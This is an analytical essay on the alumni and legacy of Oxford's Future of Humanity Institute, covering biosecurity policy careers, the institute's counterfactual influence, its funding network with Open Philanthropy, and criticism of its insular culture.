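The team had advised on British policy before the pandemic. When a parliamentary committee on national security began an inquiry into biosecurity in 2019, Nelson, Bonsall and colleagues submitted *UK Government's approach to emerging infectious diseases and bioweapons* as evidence. Four of the 15 authors gave FHI as an affiliation. The others included academics, a specialist in police crime prevention and a consultant from a biosecurity company.

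In their three-page 2020 paper, Nelson and Lewis warned the government not to "prepare to fight the last war" by planning only for natural pandemics. They wanted a permanent institute alongside government that would also deal with accidents and deliberate attacks. Its staff would advise on strategy, coordinate experts from different fields and look for promising technology. The paper gives no budget for the institute.

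Britain already had a biological security strategy from 2018, which Nelson and Lewis cited. Rishi Sunak's government replaced it in 2023. The table compares the new institute's four priorities with what came later.

| Priority in the 2020 proposal | What the government did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counter biological weapons as seriously as nuclear ones | Covered deliberate attacks in the 2023 strategy and planned a consortium on microbial forensics | A separate body to press the case within government |
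| Develop faster defences, including tests that can detect unknown pathogens | Promised a national biosurveillance network | Quick delivery |
| Promote responsible biotechnology | Created a Biosecurity Leadership Council and issued guidance on screening DNA orders | A legal duty to follow the guidance |
| Train specialists and connect government, universities and industry | Brought the sectors together on the council | An institute with its own staff and training programme |

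The council is the nearest thing to the proposed institute. It existed by September 2023, when a researcher joined it, according to the University of Birmingham's *Biosecurity Leadership Council*. But its members have other jobs, so they can advise ministers but can't do the continuous work that Nelson and Lewis had in mind.

The government said around £1.5 billion a year supported its 2023 biosecurity strategy, but that total covers many departments and includes much work they were doing anyway. In June 2025 Keir Starmer's government announced £1 billion for a National Biosecurity Centre. The name closely resembles the one in the FHI proposal, but the money is for rebuilding the state's animal disease laboratories at Weybridge in Surrey. The independent institute was never set up, though Britain did get a strategy, a council and better laboratories.

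The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* praises the ambitions of the 2023 strategy but calls for much faster delivery, including new systems to test airport wastewater for pathogens. If that is right, the government by then had more trouble carrying out plans than producing them. It is unclear whether an advisory institute would have helped. There is also no good evidence that the FHI paper shaped the strategy, since the pandemic would have forced any government to revise the 2018 version.

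### Four careers after FHI

Nelson was a public health doctor in Australia before she came to Oxford. She joined FHI as a research scholar, became acting co-lead of the biosecurity team in 2020, and then moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the London think tank behind *Future Proof*. Sandberg's citation of that report lists her, Lewis and Millett among its 11 authors, so the biosecurity team had worked with the centre before she moved there. The centre's *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy* says she would lead its main recommendations on biological threats. She was still at the centre in July 2025.

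The Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued that specialised AI tools for biology probably need different safeguards from general language models, whose misuse had received most of the attention. It asked AISI to assess the specialised tools' risks but warned the government against restrictions that would unduly hinder research, because scientists mostly use these tools for good purposes.

Millett went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) as founding executive director, appointed by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the American nonprofit that set it up. EBRC's *Piers Millet*, a council member's profile from an American engineering biology consortium, still gave him that title in mid-2026. He had already worked for the Biological Weapons Convention for more than a decade and had been deputy head of the small office that supports it, according to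 NTI's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS)*. He probably worked at FHI part-time, since he listed FHI, iGEM and a private company in the 2019 evidence to Parliament.

IBBIS develops standards and tools that help laboratories and companies prevent misuse. It is best known for its work on DNA synthesis screening, which means checking whether an order for custom-made DNA is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. IBBIS offers free software that makes screening cheaper for small companies, but it cannot require anyone to use the software. Where screening is voluntary, companies that screen bear a cost that their competitors can avoid, so many biosecurity specialists want governments to make it compulsory.

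Snyder-Beattie directs the most grant money. He spent five years at FHI, first as a programme manager and then as director of research, according to Open Philanthropy's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*. He now runs biosecurity at the same foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving. He directs over $200 million in grantmaking, according to his staff profile there, also titled *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*. That is about 11 times FHI's largest award, made in 2018. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page lists more than $260 million and 140 grants, an average of nearly $1.9 million each. Those totals include money he did not direct, because they go back to about 2015, when he was still at FHI.

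The foundation's grants support cheap protective masks, ultraviolet light that disinfects shared rooms, sequencing methods that can detect unknown pathogens, DNA screening, and work on international norms. Nelson and Lewis had asked the British state for several of these things in 2020. But the ideas were common among biosecurity researchers, and Snyder-Beattie could have learned of them without FHI.

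In 2026 Snyder-Beattie's team at Coefficient Giving invited proposals for preventing engineered biological threats and for responding if prevention fails. Initial descriptions of up to 500 words were due by 11 May. Coefficient Giving cited progress in AI as a reason for the call, because AI might make it easier for malicious people to pursue new biological weapons. A single large funder can start work quickly where governments are slow, but researchers whose ideas don't appeal to his team may have few other places to apply.

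Lewis's career is the hardest of the four to trace. While at FHI, he wrote a long guide for 80,000 Hours, *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*. An undated University of Oxford page lists him in a mathematical ecology group. His job at the end of 2026 does not seem to be public.

Jonas Sandbrink counts as an affiliate because his tie to FHI was looser. He worked with the institute on risks from new technology and later advised both the Cabinet Office and Google DeepMind on biosecurity, according to the European Leadership Network. Sandbrink, Nelson and Millett all signed a July 2025 statement on AI and biology that NTI (2025) published. Sandbrink signed in a personal capacity and the other two under their new employers' names, so the list of signatories does not show their past connection to FHI.

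### Why they went into policy and funding

Some of FHI's biosecurity researchers had come from policy. Millett knew the diplomats in Geneva long before he joined FHI. Nelson had dealt with outbreaks as a doctor and had consulted for the World Health Organization and an American commission on biodefence. FHI gave them time to think about the worst cases, but they already understood how governments handle disease. Leike and Armstrong had no equivalent experience, and there was hardly any AI policy they could have worked on.

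Biosecurity also had institutions that researchers could join. By 2017 the field had a treaty, the World Health Organization and public health agencies in most countries, whereas Britain had no public body for testing advanced AI until 2023. A researcher with a proposal on laboratory safety could usually find an official responsible for reading it.

Their subject may have pushed them away from academic careers. University researchers advance by publishing, and the team had argued in its work on information hazards that some findings should stay private. Somebody who takes that seriously can be more useful advising an official or deciding which projects to fund. Before he became a funder, Snyder-Beattie had also helped write about how funders should weigh risky research. None of the four seems to have given this explanation, though, and Oxford's hiring freeze would have left Nelson and Lewis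 with little future at FHI anyway.

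## How much of the alumni's influence can be credited to the institute

How much credit FHI deserves for its alumni's influence depends on its counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the institute. Jan Leike had a doctorate in reinforcement learning when he joined FHI, Miles Brundage had chosen AI policy four years before he arrived, and Piers Millett already knew the diplomats in Geneva. All three later took influential jobs, but nobody can observe what they would have done without FHI, so all the evidence is indirect.

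People who credit FHI with its alumni's careers may mean that it trained them, supplied ideas they took with them, or connected them to each other and to funders. Sceptics reply that it picked people who would have done well anyway. If FHI trained people, alumni should have done better than similar people who never went there. If it mostly picked well, alumni should have had strong records before they came, and rejected applicants should have done about as well. Showing that alumni took ideas from FHI would require a government or company document that uses an idea traceable to FHI and hard to find elsewhere. Connections are easier to check, because a job or a grant often follows a known introduction.

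These claims can all be true of the same person, and FHI deserves some credit even for just choosing people well if nobody else would have hired them. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it knew of no other group with a comparable focus and record on strategic questions about AI risk. A researcher with those interests had few other places to apply, so FHI may have kept some people in the field simply by paying them.

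### What the low acceptance rate can explain

Just under 5% of the roughly 400 applicants started in the first two cohorts of the Research Scholars Programme, so selection could explain much of the scholars' later success. If 40 of the applicants would have reached influential posts without FHI, a random draw for the 19 places would have picked about two of them. FHI's committee chose carefully, so it should have found more. If it found ten, just over half of the scholars would have reached influential posts, compared with 8% of the other applicants, even if the programme had taught the scholars nothing in two years.

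FHI's hiring committee was probably not very good at judging candidates. Sandberg estimates that FHI offered only about 30% of its recruits a contract extension, so it evidently didn't trust its first impressions. Anyone who stayed for a decade, as Toby Ord did, had therefore been selected at least twice, which makes the influence of long-serving researchers especially poor evidence of what FHI taught them.

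Researchers often try to separate a programme's effect from its choice of people by comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. FHI does not appear to have published such a comparison, and its cohorts were too small for one to show much. If seven of the nine scholars in the first cohort had reached influential posts, compared with three of the nine applicants who came closest to joining them, the difference would look large, but chance could still explain it. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

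In this example, ten of the 18 people succeeded, and there are 43,758 ways to choose ten people from 18. At least seven of the ten are scholars in 3,357 of these, and at least seven are near-misses in another 3,357. A gap at least this large would therefore occur by chance about 15% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.15), and researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they rule out chance.

Pooling the first two cohorts would help only if the programme made a very large difference. If 15 of the 19 scholars and 6 of the 19 near-misses succeeded, *p* would fall to about 0.008. If 14 scholars and 10 near-misses succeeded, *p* would be about 0.31, even though a difference of that size would still make the programme well worth running.

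Besides involving small numbers, the comparison could make the programme look weaker than it was, because some applicants who narrowly missed a place may have gone to GovAI or other organisations that FHI helped to start, and so been influenced by FHI anyway. Whoever ran the comparison would also have to decide which posts count as influential, ideally before looking up where anyone went. Even a clear result wouldn't separate the effect of what scholars learned from the effects of whom they met and of having Oxford on a CV.

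### What scholars and fellows reported

The remaining evidence on training is mostly participants' own accounts. Two of the three sources concern FHI. The third comes from MATS, a later fellowship for AI safety researchers, and is useful because its alumni answered after they had moved on from the program.

| | Research scholars, 2020 | Summer fellows, 2020 | MATS alumni, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
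| Who answered | About 11 of 19 | All 27 | 123, of whom MATS analysed 106 |
| Who collected the answers | The programme's project manager | The fellowship's two organisers | MATS |
| Form | Written comments | Ratings and comments | Questionnaire on jobs, funding and benefits |
| Main result | Mostly warm, with complaints about guidance | 8.6 out of 10 compared with the alternative | Skills, résumé and connections all mentioned often |
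| Main bias | The manager selected and edited the comments | Little effort to draw out criticism | Successful alumni more likely to reply |

The scholars quoted in *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* talk more about freedom than instruction. One called joining the best career decision available at the time, because the programme supported them while they got established in a new field. Another thought it had helped their personal growth and "soft skills" much more than their career or their impact on the world. Several mentioned a lack of structure or oversight, and a philosopher wanted more senior colleagues who could help with philosophy. The complaints are more informative than the praise, because the programme's manager was advertising it and warned that the sample was probably unrepresentative.

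Open Philanthropy had noticed the same gap before the programme existed. In its 2017 grant announcement, it worried that FHI's junior researchers worked without much attention from a senior scientist and that Bostrom gave them relatively little guidance. It also described FHI's technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology as somewhat limited. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that FHI taught its researchers their skills. They may have learned by doing instead, and some of their work was serious. Scholars advised the Czech and British governments on COVID-19 and the Mexican government on its AI strategy.

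The summer fellowship produced more systematic data. The organisers directly asked fellows to compare the six weeks with what they would otherwise have done, and nobody gave less than 5 out of 10, a score the organisers treated as roughly a tie. But fellows had to imagine the alternative, and in 2020 the pandemic left many people with little else to do.

Fellows gained contacts more reliably than skills. Before the fellowship, the median fellow knew five people they could ask for advice who had more experience of long-term questions, and they added six more. The organisers thought eight of the 27 fellows had gained significant research skills, and most of those eight had done little research before. One fellow went straight to a paid job with their mentor. The organisers judged the fellowship clearly worthwhile but not clearly an outstanding success, and expected most of its benefits to appear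 later. They planned another survey after six months, but it is unclear whether they published one.

MATS asked its alumni how the programme had helped them. Its written summary ranks connections and credentials above skills, but in its table better research or technical skills come first, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The summary's ranking holds only if the last three are combined, for a total of 75 mentions. The respondents chose to take part, and MATS warns that they were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

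MATS pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, which is far more supervision than FHI's scholars described. If its alumni still mention their résumés almost as often as their skills, FHI's scholars probably owed even less of their progress to instruction. The comparison is imperfect because FHI's scholars were choosing a direction, while MATS fellows mostly join a mentor's research. Still, all three sources suggest that FHI was better at giving people time, contacts and a respected name than at teaching them.

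### Following one idea from paper to policy

FHI's ideas could spread without its alumni. According to Ough, Sam Altman, who never worked at FHI and later ran OpenAI, called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Crediting FHI with what an alumnus did is harder, because it requires showing that the person took a particular idea from the institute and that an organisation acted on it.

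The unilateralist's curse is a good test case because it can be traced to a 2016 paper by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg. The idea is that even a group of careful people can behave recklessly, because one mistaken member is enough to cause harm.

If a harmful experiment has a true value of −1 and each laboratory's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, a laboratory sees a benefit only when its error is larger than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one laboratory goes ahead is 58% with five laboratories and 97% with twenty, even though each laboratory is just as careful.

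Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a principle of conformity, under which members give weight to the group's judgement before acting on their own. If the five laboratories ran the experiment only when at least three of them favoured it, the chance of it being run would fall from 58% to 3%. Sandberg says institutions that coordinate such decisions would be better still.

The biosecurity team brought this reasoning closer to policy, first in its 2019 paper on information hazards and then in the "no-undercut" rule that Nelson and Lewis mentioned in 2020. If that rule meant respecting other people's refusals to publish, it was close to the principle of conformity. But the link to the 2016 paper is inferred from this resemblance, and the government never set up the institute that Nelson and Lewis proposed.

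Sandberg writes that FHI researchers helped other organisations with their policies on hazardous information, but he doesn't name the organisations, so readers can't check what the policies say. Google DeepMind's safety framework contains related reasoning about safeguards that work only if every company adopts them, and Allan Dafoe, who helped announce it, came from FHI. But economists had long studied cases where protection is only as good as its weakest contributor, and a company with competitors could reach the same conclusion on its own. A citation or an early draft might settle whether the reasoning came from FHI, and one may well exist.

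Other ideas are easier to trace, but only part of the way to a decision. Sandberg reports that the Paymaster General, a British government minister, spoke favourably of *Future Proof* in a speech, which shows that it got a minister's attention but not that it affected a decision. He also warns against giving FHI sole credit for the fields it worked in, since outside associates did most of the work of building some of them. Effective altruists, in turn, influenced how FHI chose its questions.

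### The funder FHI shared with its successors

Funding is better documented than intellectual influence. Open Philanthropy's £1.6 million grant in 2017 was mainly for reserves and new staff. FHI was spending about £1 million a year and planned to raise its unrestricted reserves from £327,000 to £1.3 million, which would let it offer people jobs without waiting to hear about other grants. Open Philanthropy had earlier paid for FHI to hire Millett, so it deserves some of the credit for bringing him there.

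The 2018 awards were worth up to £13.4 million over three years, slightly more than Sandberg's figure of £13.3 million. When Open Philanthropy last updated the figures, in January 2021, it had committed $12.3 million, or roughly £9 million at 2018 exchange rates. The rest depended on hiring, which the faculty had frozen by then. Open Philanthropy may therefore never have paid out some of the money that Sandberg calls unspent.

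Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant and the smaller awards it lists bring the total to about $20 million, excluding a 2016 biosecurity grant. The foundation also kept funding the people who left. It recommended $1.5 million for GovAI after the team left Oxford, and four more grants totalling $4.4 million between November 2024 and February 2025. The two February 2025 grants equalled 29% of GovAI's spending that year. The foundation's share had been about four-fifths up to mid-2022, so GovAI may have become less dependent on it, unless other large grants followed.

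At least three FHI alumni became grantmakers at Open Philanthropy. Snyder-Beattie still runs its biosecurity programme. Nick Beckstead was a research fellow at FHI before he became a programme officer at the foundation, according to the EA Forum's *Nick Beckstead*. He joined in 2014, the year FHI published a policy report he had written with Bostrom and others, and later investigated both of the foundation's large grants to FHI. Neither grant announcement mentions that he had worked at FHI, although both say that FHI staff read the text before publication.

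The reservations published in 2017 show that Beckstead gave the grant some scrutiny. The announcement listed four concerns about FHI as an organisation, but it omitted FHI's relationship with the Faculty of Philosophy, which later did the institute the most damage. An investigator with no history at FHI might also have missed this.

FHI hired Daniel Dewey as a technical AI safety researcher, and he later became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for risks from advanced AI. After he left that job, the foundation recommended $175,000 for his own alignment project and related work. Beckstead, also a former FHI researcher, investigated the grant. A second grant of the same size followed.

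To a critic this looks like a closed circle. A defender could reply that hardly anyone else understood the subject well enough to judge grants when Open Philanthropy began funding it in 2015. Open Philanthropy also involved more people in some later decisions. According to Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, a committee set the size of the May 2020 grant for research scholars by combining its members' judgements.

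The money is good evidence that FHI belonged to a network that helped its members find work and funding. It is weaker evidence of counterfactual influence, because Open Philanthropy's donors would have given the money to somebody, and other programme officers might have chosen many of the same projects. FHI deserves credit only for the difference, which nobody seems to have measured.

A tight network also exposes its members to the same risks. In November 2021 Beckstead left to run the Future Fund, a grantmaking programme funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Ough describes a summer when FHI staff and their neighbours were constantly travelling to the Bahamas, where FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was planning his philanthropy. Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved. FTX collapsed in late 2022, the whole Future Fund team resigned, and Bankman-Fried's fraud damaged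 the reputations of effective altruism and FHI. Beckstead later co-founded and became chief executive of the Secure AI Project, which develops and promotes policies to reduce severe harm from AI.

### Criticism of a narrow culture

Twelve days after FHI closed, the Guardian published *‘Eugenics on steroids’* (Anthony, 2024), whose headline called the institute's legacy "toxic and contested". The article noted how many technology billionaires had praised FHI. Its title refers to the charge of eugenics that critics such as Émile Torres make against longtermism. Torres found Bostrom's 1996 email, and according to Ough, Torres and others took the email and Bostrom's apology as evidence for the charge. *Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the argument to the whole AI safety community and contends that a field with these roots does not treat discrimination as catastrophic enough to address.

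FHI's researchers did spend years on human enhancement, as critics say, and in 2014 Shulman and Bostrom published a paper on selecting embryos for cognitive ability. But the history of an idea doesn't determine what people do with it later, and alumni who test AI models or study laboratory accidents are not working on heredity.

The complaint about priorities is stronger. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, which sets out Open Philanthropy's policy, Berger and Oehlsen write that they often find proposed regulation of smaller-scale harms overly restrictive. A foundation is entitled to that opinion, but organisations that rely on its money may hesitate to disagree.

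Ahmed and colleagues make a narrower argument in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They found that web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions had helped to join people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety into a single community with shared ideas and methods. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the dangers, including a heavy reliance on trust and reputation and too much policy influence for a small group. As a remedy, it proposes that researchers share their materials and document their checks so that outsiders can challenge them.

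FHI's own work helps explain why a monoculture would matter. The majority vote among five laboratories cuts the risk to 3% only if they make their mistakes independently. If they all learned from the same people and share every error, the vote is no safer than one laboratory's judgement, and the risk returns to 16%. Similarly, advisers in a company, a ministry and a think tank are a weaker check on each other if they started from the same assumptions.

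There are signs of such a culture at FHI. One research scholar wrote that the programme's "extremely consequentialist flavour", its habit of judging everything by results, took some getting used to. One of the 27 summer fellows complained of too much of an "in" culture. The divide also appears in published research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed more than 6,000 papers and found that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly stay within their own field, though this doesn't show which group is excluding the other.

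Berger and Oehlsen reply that Open Philanthropy deliberately funds people who disagree with it and with each other. It funded groups that reached opposing conclusions about whether language models help people make biological weapons, and it gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking. These are real disagreements about how large an extreme risk is, but they do not show that the foundation would support someone who thinks extreme risks already get too much attention.

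FHI's staff included dissenters such as Eric Drexler, who rejected the picture of a single superintelligent agent, and Carla Cremer, who became a public critic of the institute's research. Their dissent makes it harder to argue that everyone who came out of FHI thinks alike, but it doesn't resolve the worry about funding, which extends to journalism on the subject. Asterisk, the magazine that published Ough's history of FHI, discloses in the article that it receives money from Open Philanthropy.

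### What dispersal gained and lost

Many of the departures that admirers describe as FHI's legacy happened while the institute was still open. Leike left within about six months of joining, Brundage in 2018 and GovAI in 2021. Their later work shows that an institute can have influence through regular staff turnover, but it isn't evidence that closing FHI did any good.

FHI's remaining researchers might also have stayed together. Ough reports that senior staff considered hiring a chief executive to manage the institute, joining an Oxford college, moving to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university. They were reluctant to give up the Oxford connection. An independent FHI would have had to raise money while Bostrom's reputation was at its lowest, but GovAI had shown that a team could survive leaving the university.

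Dispersal clearly helped the work on AI governance and biosecurity to spread. A philosophy institute could not have tested models for the British government or handed out $200 million in biosecurity grants. FHI's research on the far future had no such obvious employers. In a 2018 paper on why nobody has found signs of alien civilisations, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord showed that scientists know so little about the steps from chemistry to intelligent life that even an optimist cannot rule out an almost empty universe. Drexler and Ord now work on AI. Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote papers with Ord on the natural rate of human extinction and with Sandberg and Drexler on the rarity of intelligent life, directs grants.

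Some of this long-range research continues, though its best-known researchers now work at separate organisations. Sandberg has joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research and has been writing a large book on the physical limits of what civilisations can achieve. Bostrom founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative and is its director of research, according to his website's *Media resources and contact information*.

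It is uncertain whether FHI's researchers needed a shared building. Sandberg recalls that he often failed to reach his desk in the morning because colleagues drew him into conversations on the way. But a member he quotes thought FHI had depended on rare people and an intellectual culture, and that the culture had already spread through the effective altruism network, which would make a shared building less important.

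The 2020 summer fellowship, which was held online, provides a little evidence that sharing a building mattered. Fellows rated their default online office at 0.06 on a scale where 0 was neutral and 2 was very valuable, and they had few research discussions on their messaging system. But most of the fellows had never met, whereas FHI's former researchers have known each other for years and can still write papers together.

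Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a similar trade-off across the field. Researchers who built their own institutions avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps gave up some of its strengths. FHI had tried to avoid the drawbacks and keep the strengths by sheltering unconventional researchers inside a university. That arrangement has not reappeared on the same scale, although the alumni have joined or founded many organisations of other kinds.

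At the pub where FHI's staff gathered after the closure, Ord said that perhaps nothing would replace the kind of organisation it had been, and that perhaps this was all right. Sandberg also finds some comfort in the timing, because institutes can outlive their purpose and keep using resources. That argument works better for AI governance, which many organisations now work on, than for questions that no company or ministry needs answered. For anyone who wants to start a similar institute, Sandberg recommends seeking long-term funding with few restrictions rather than a large sum.
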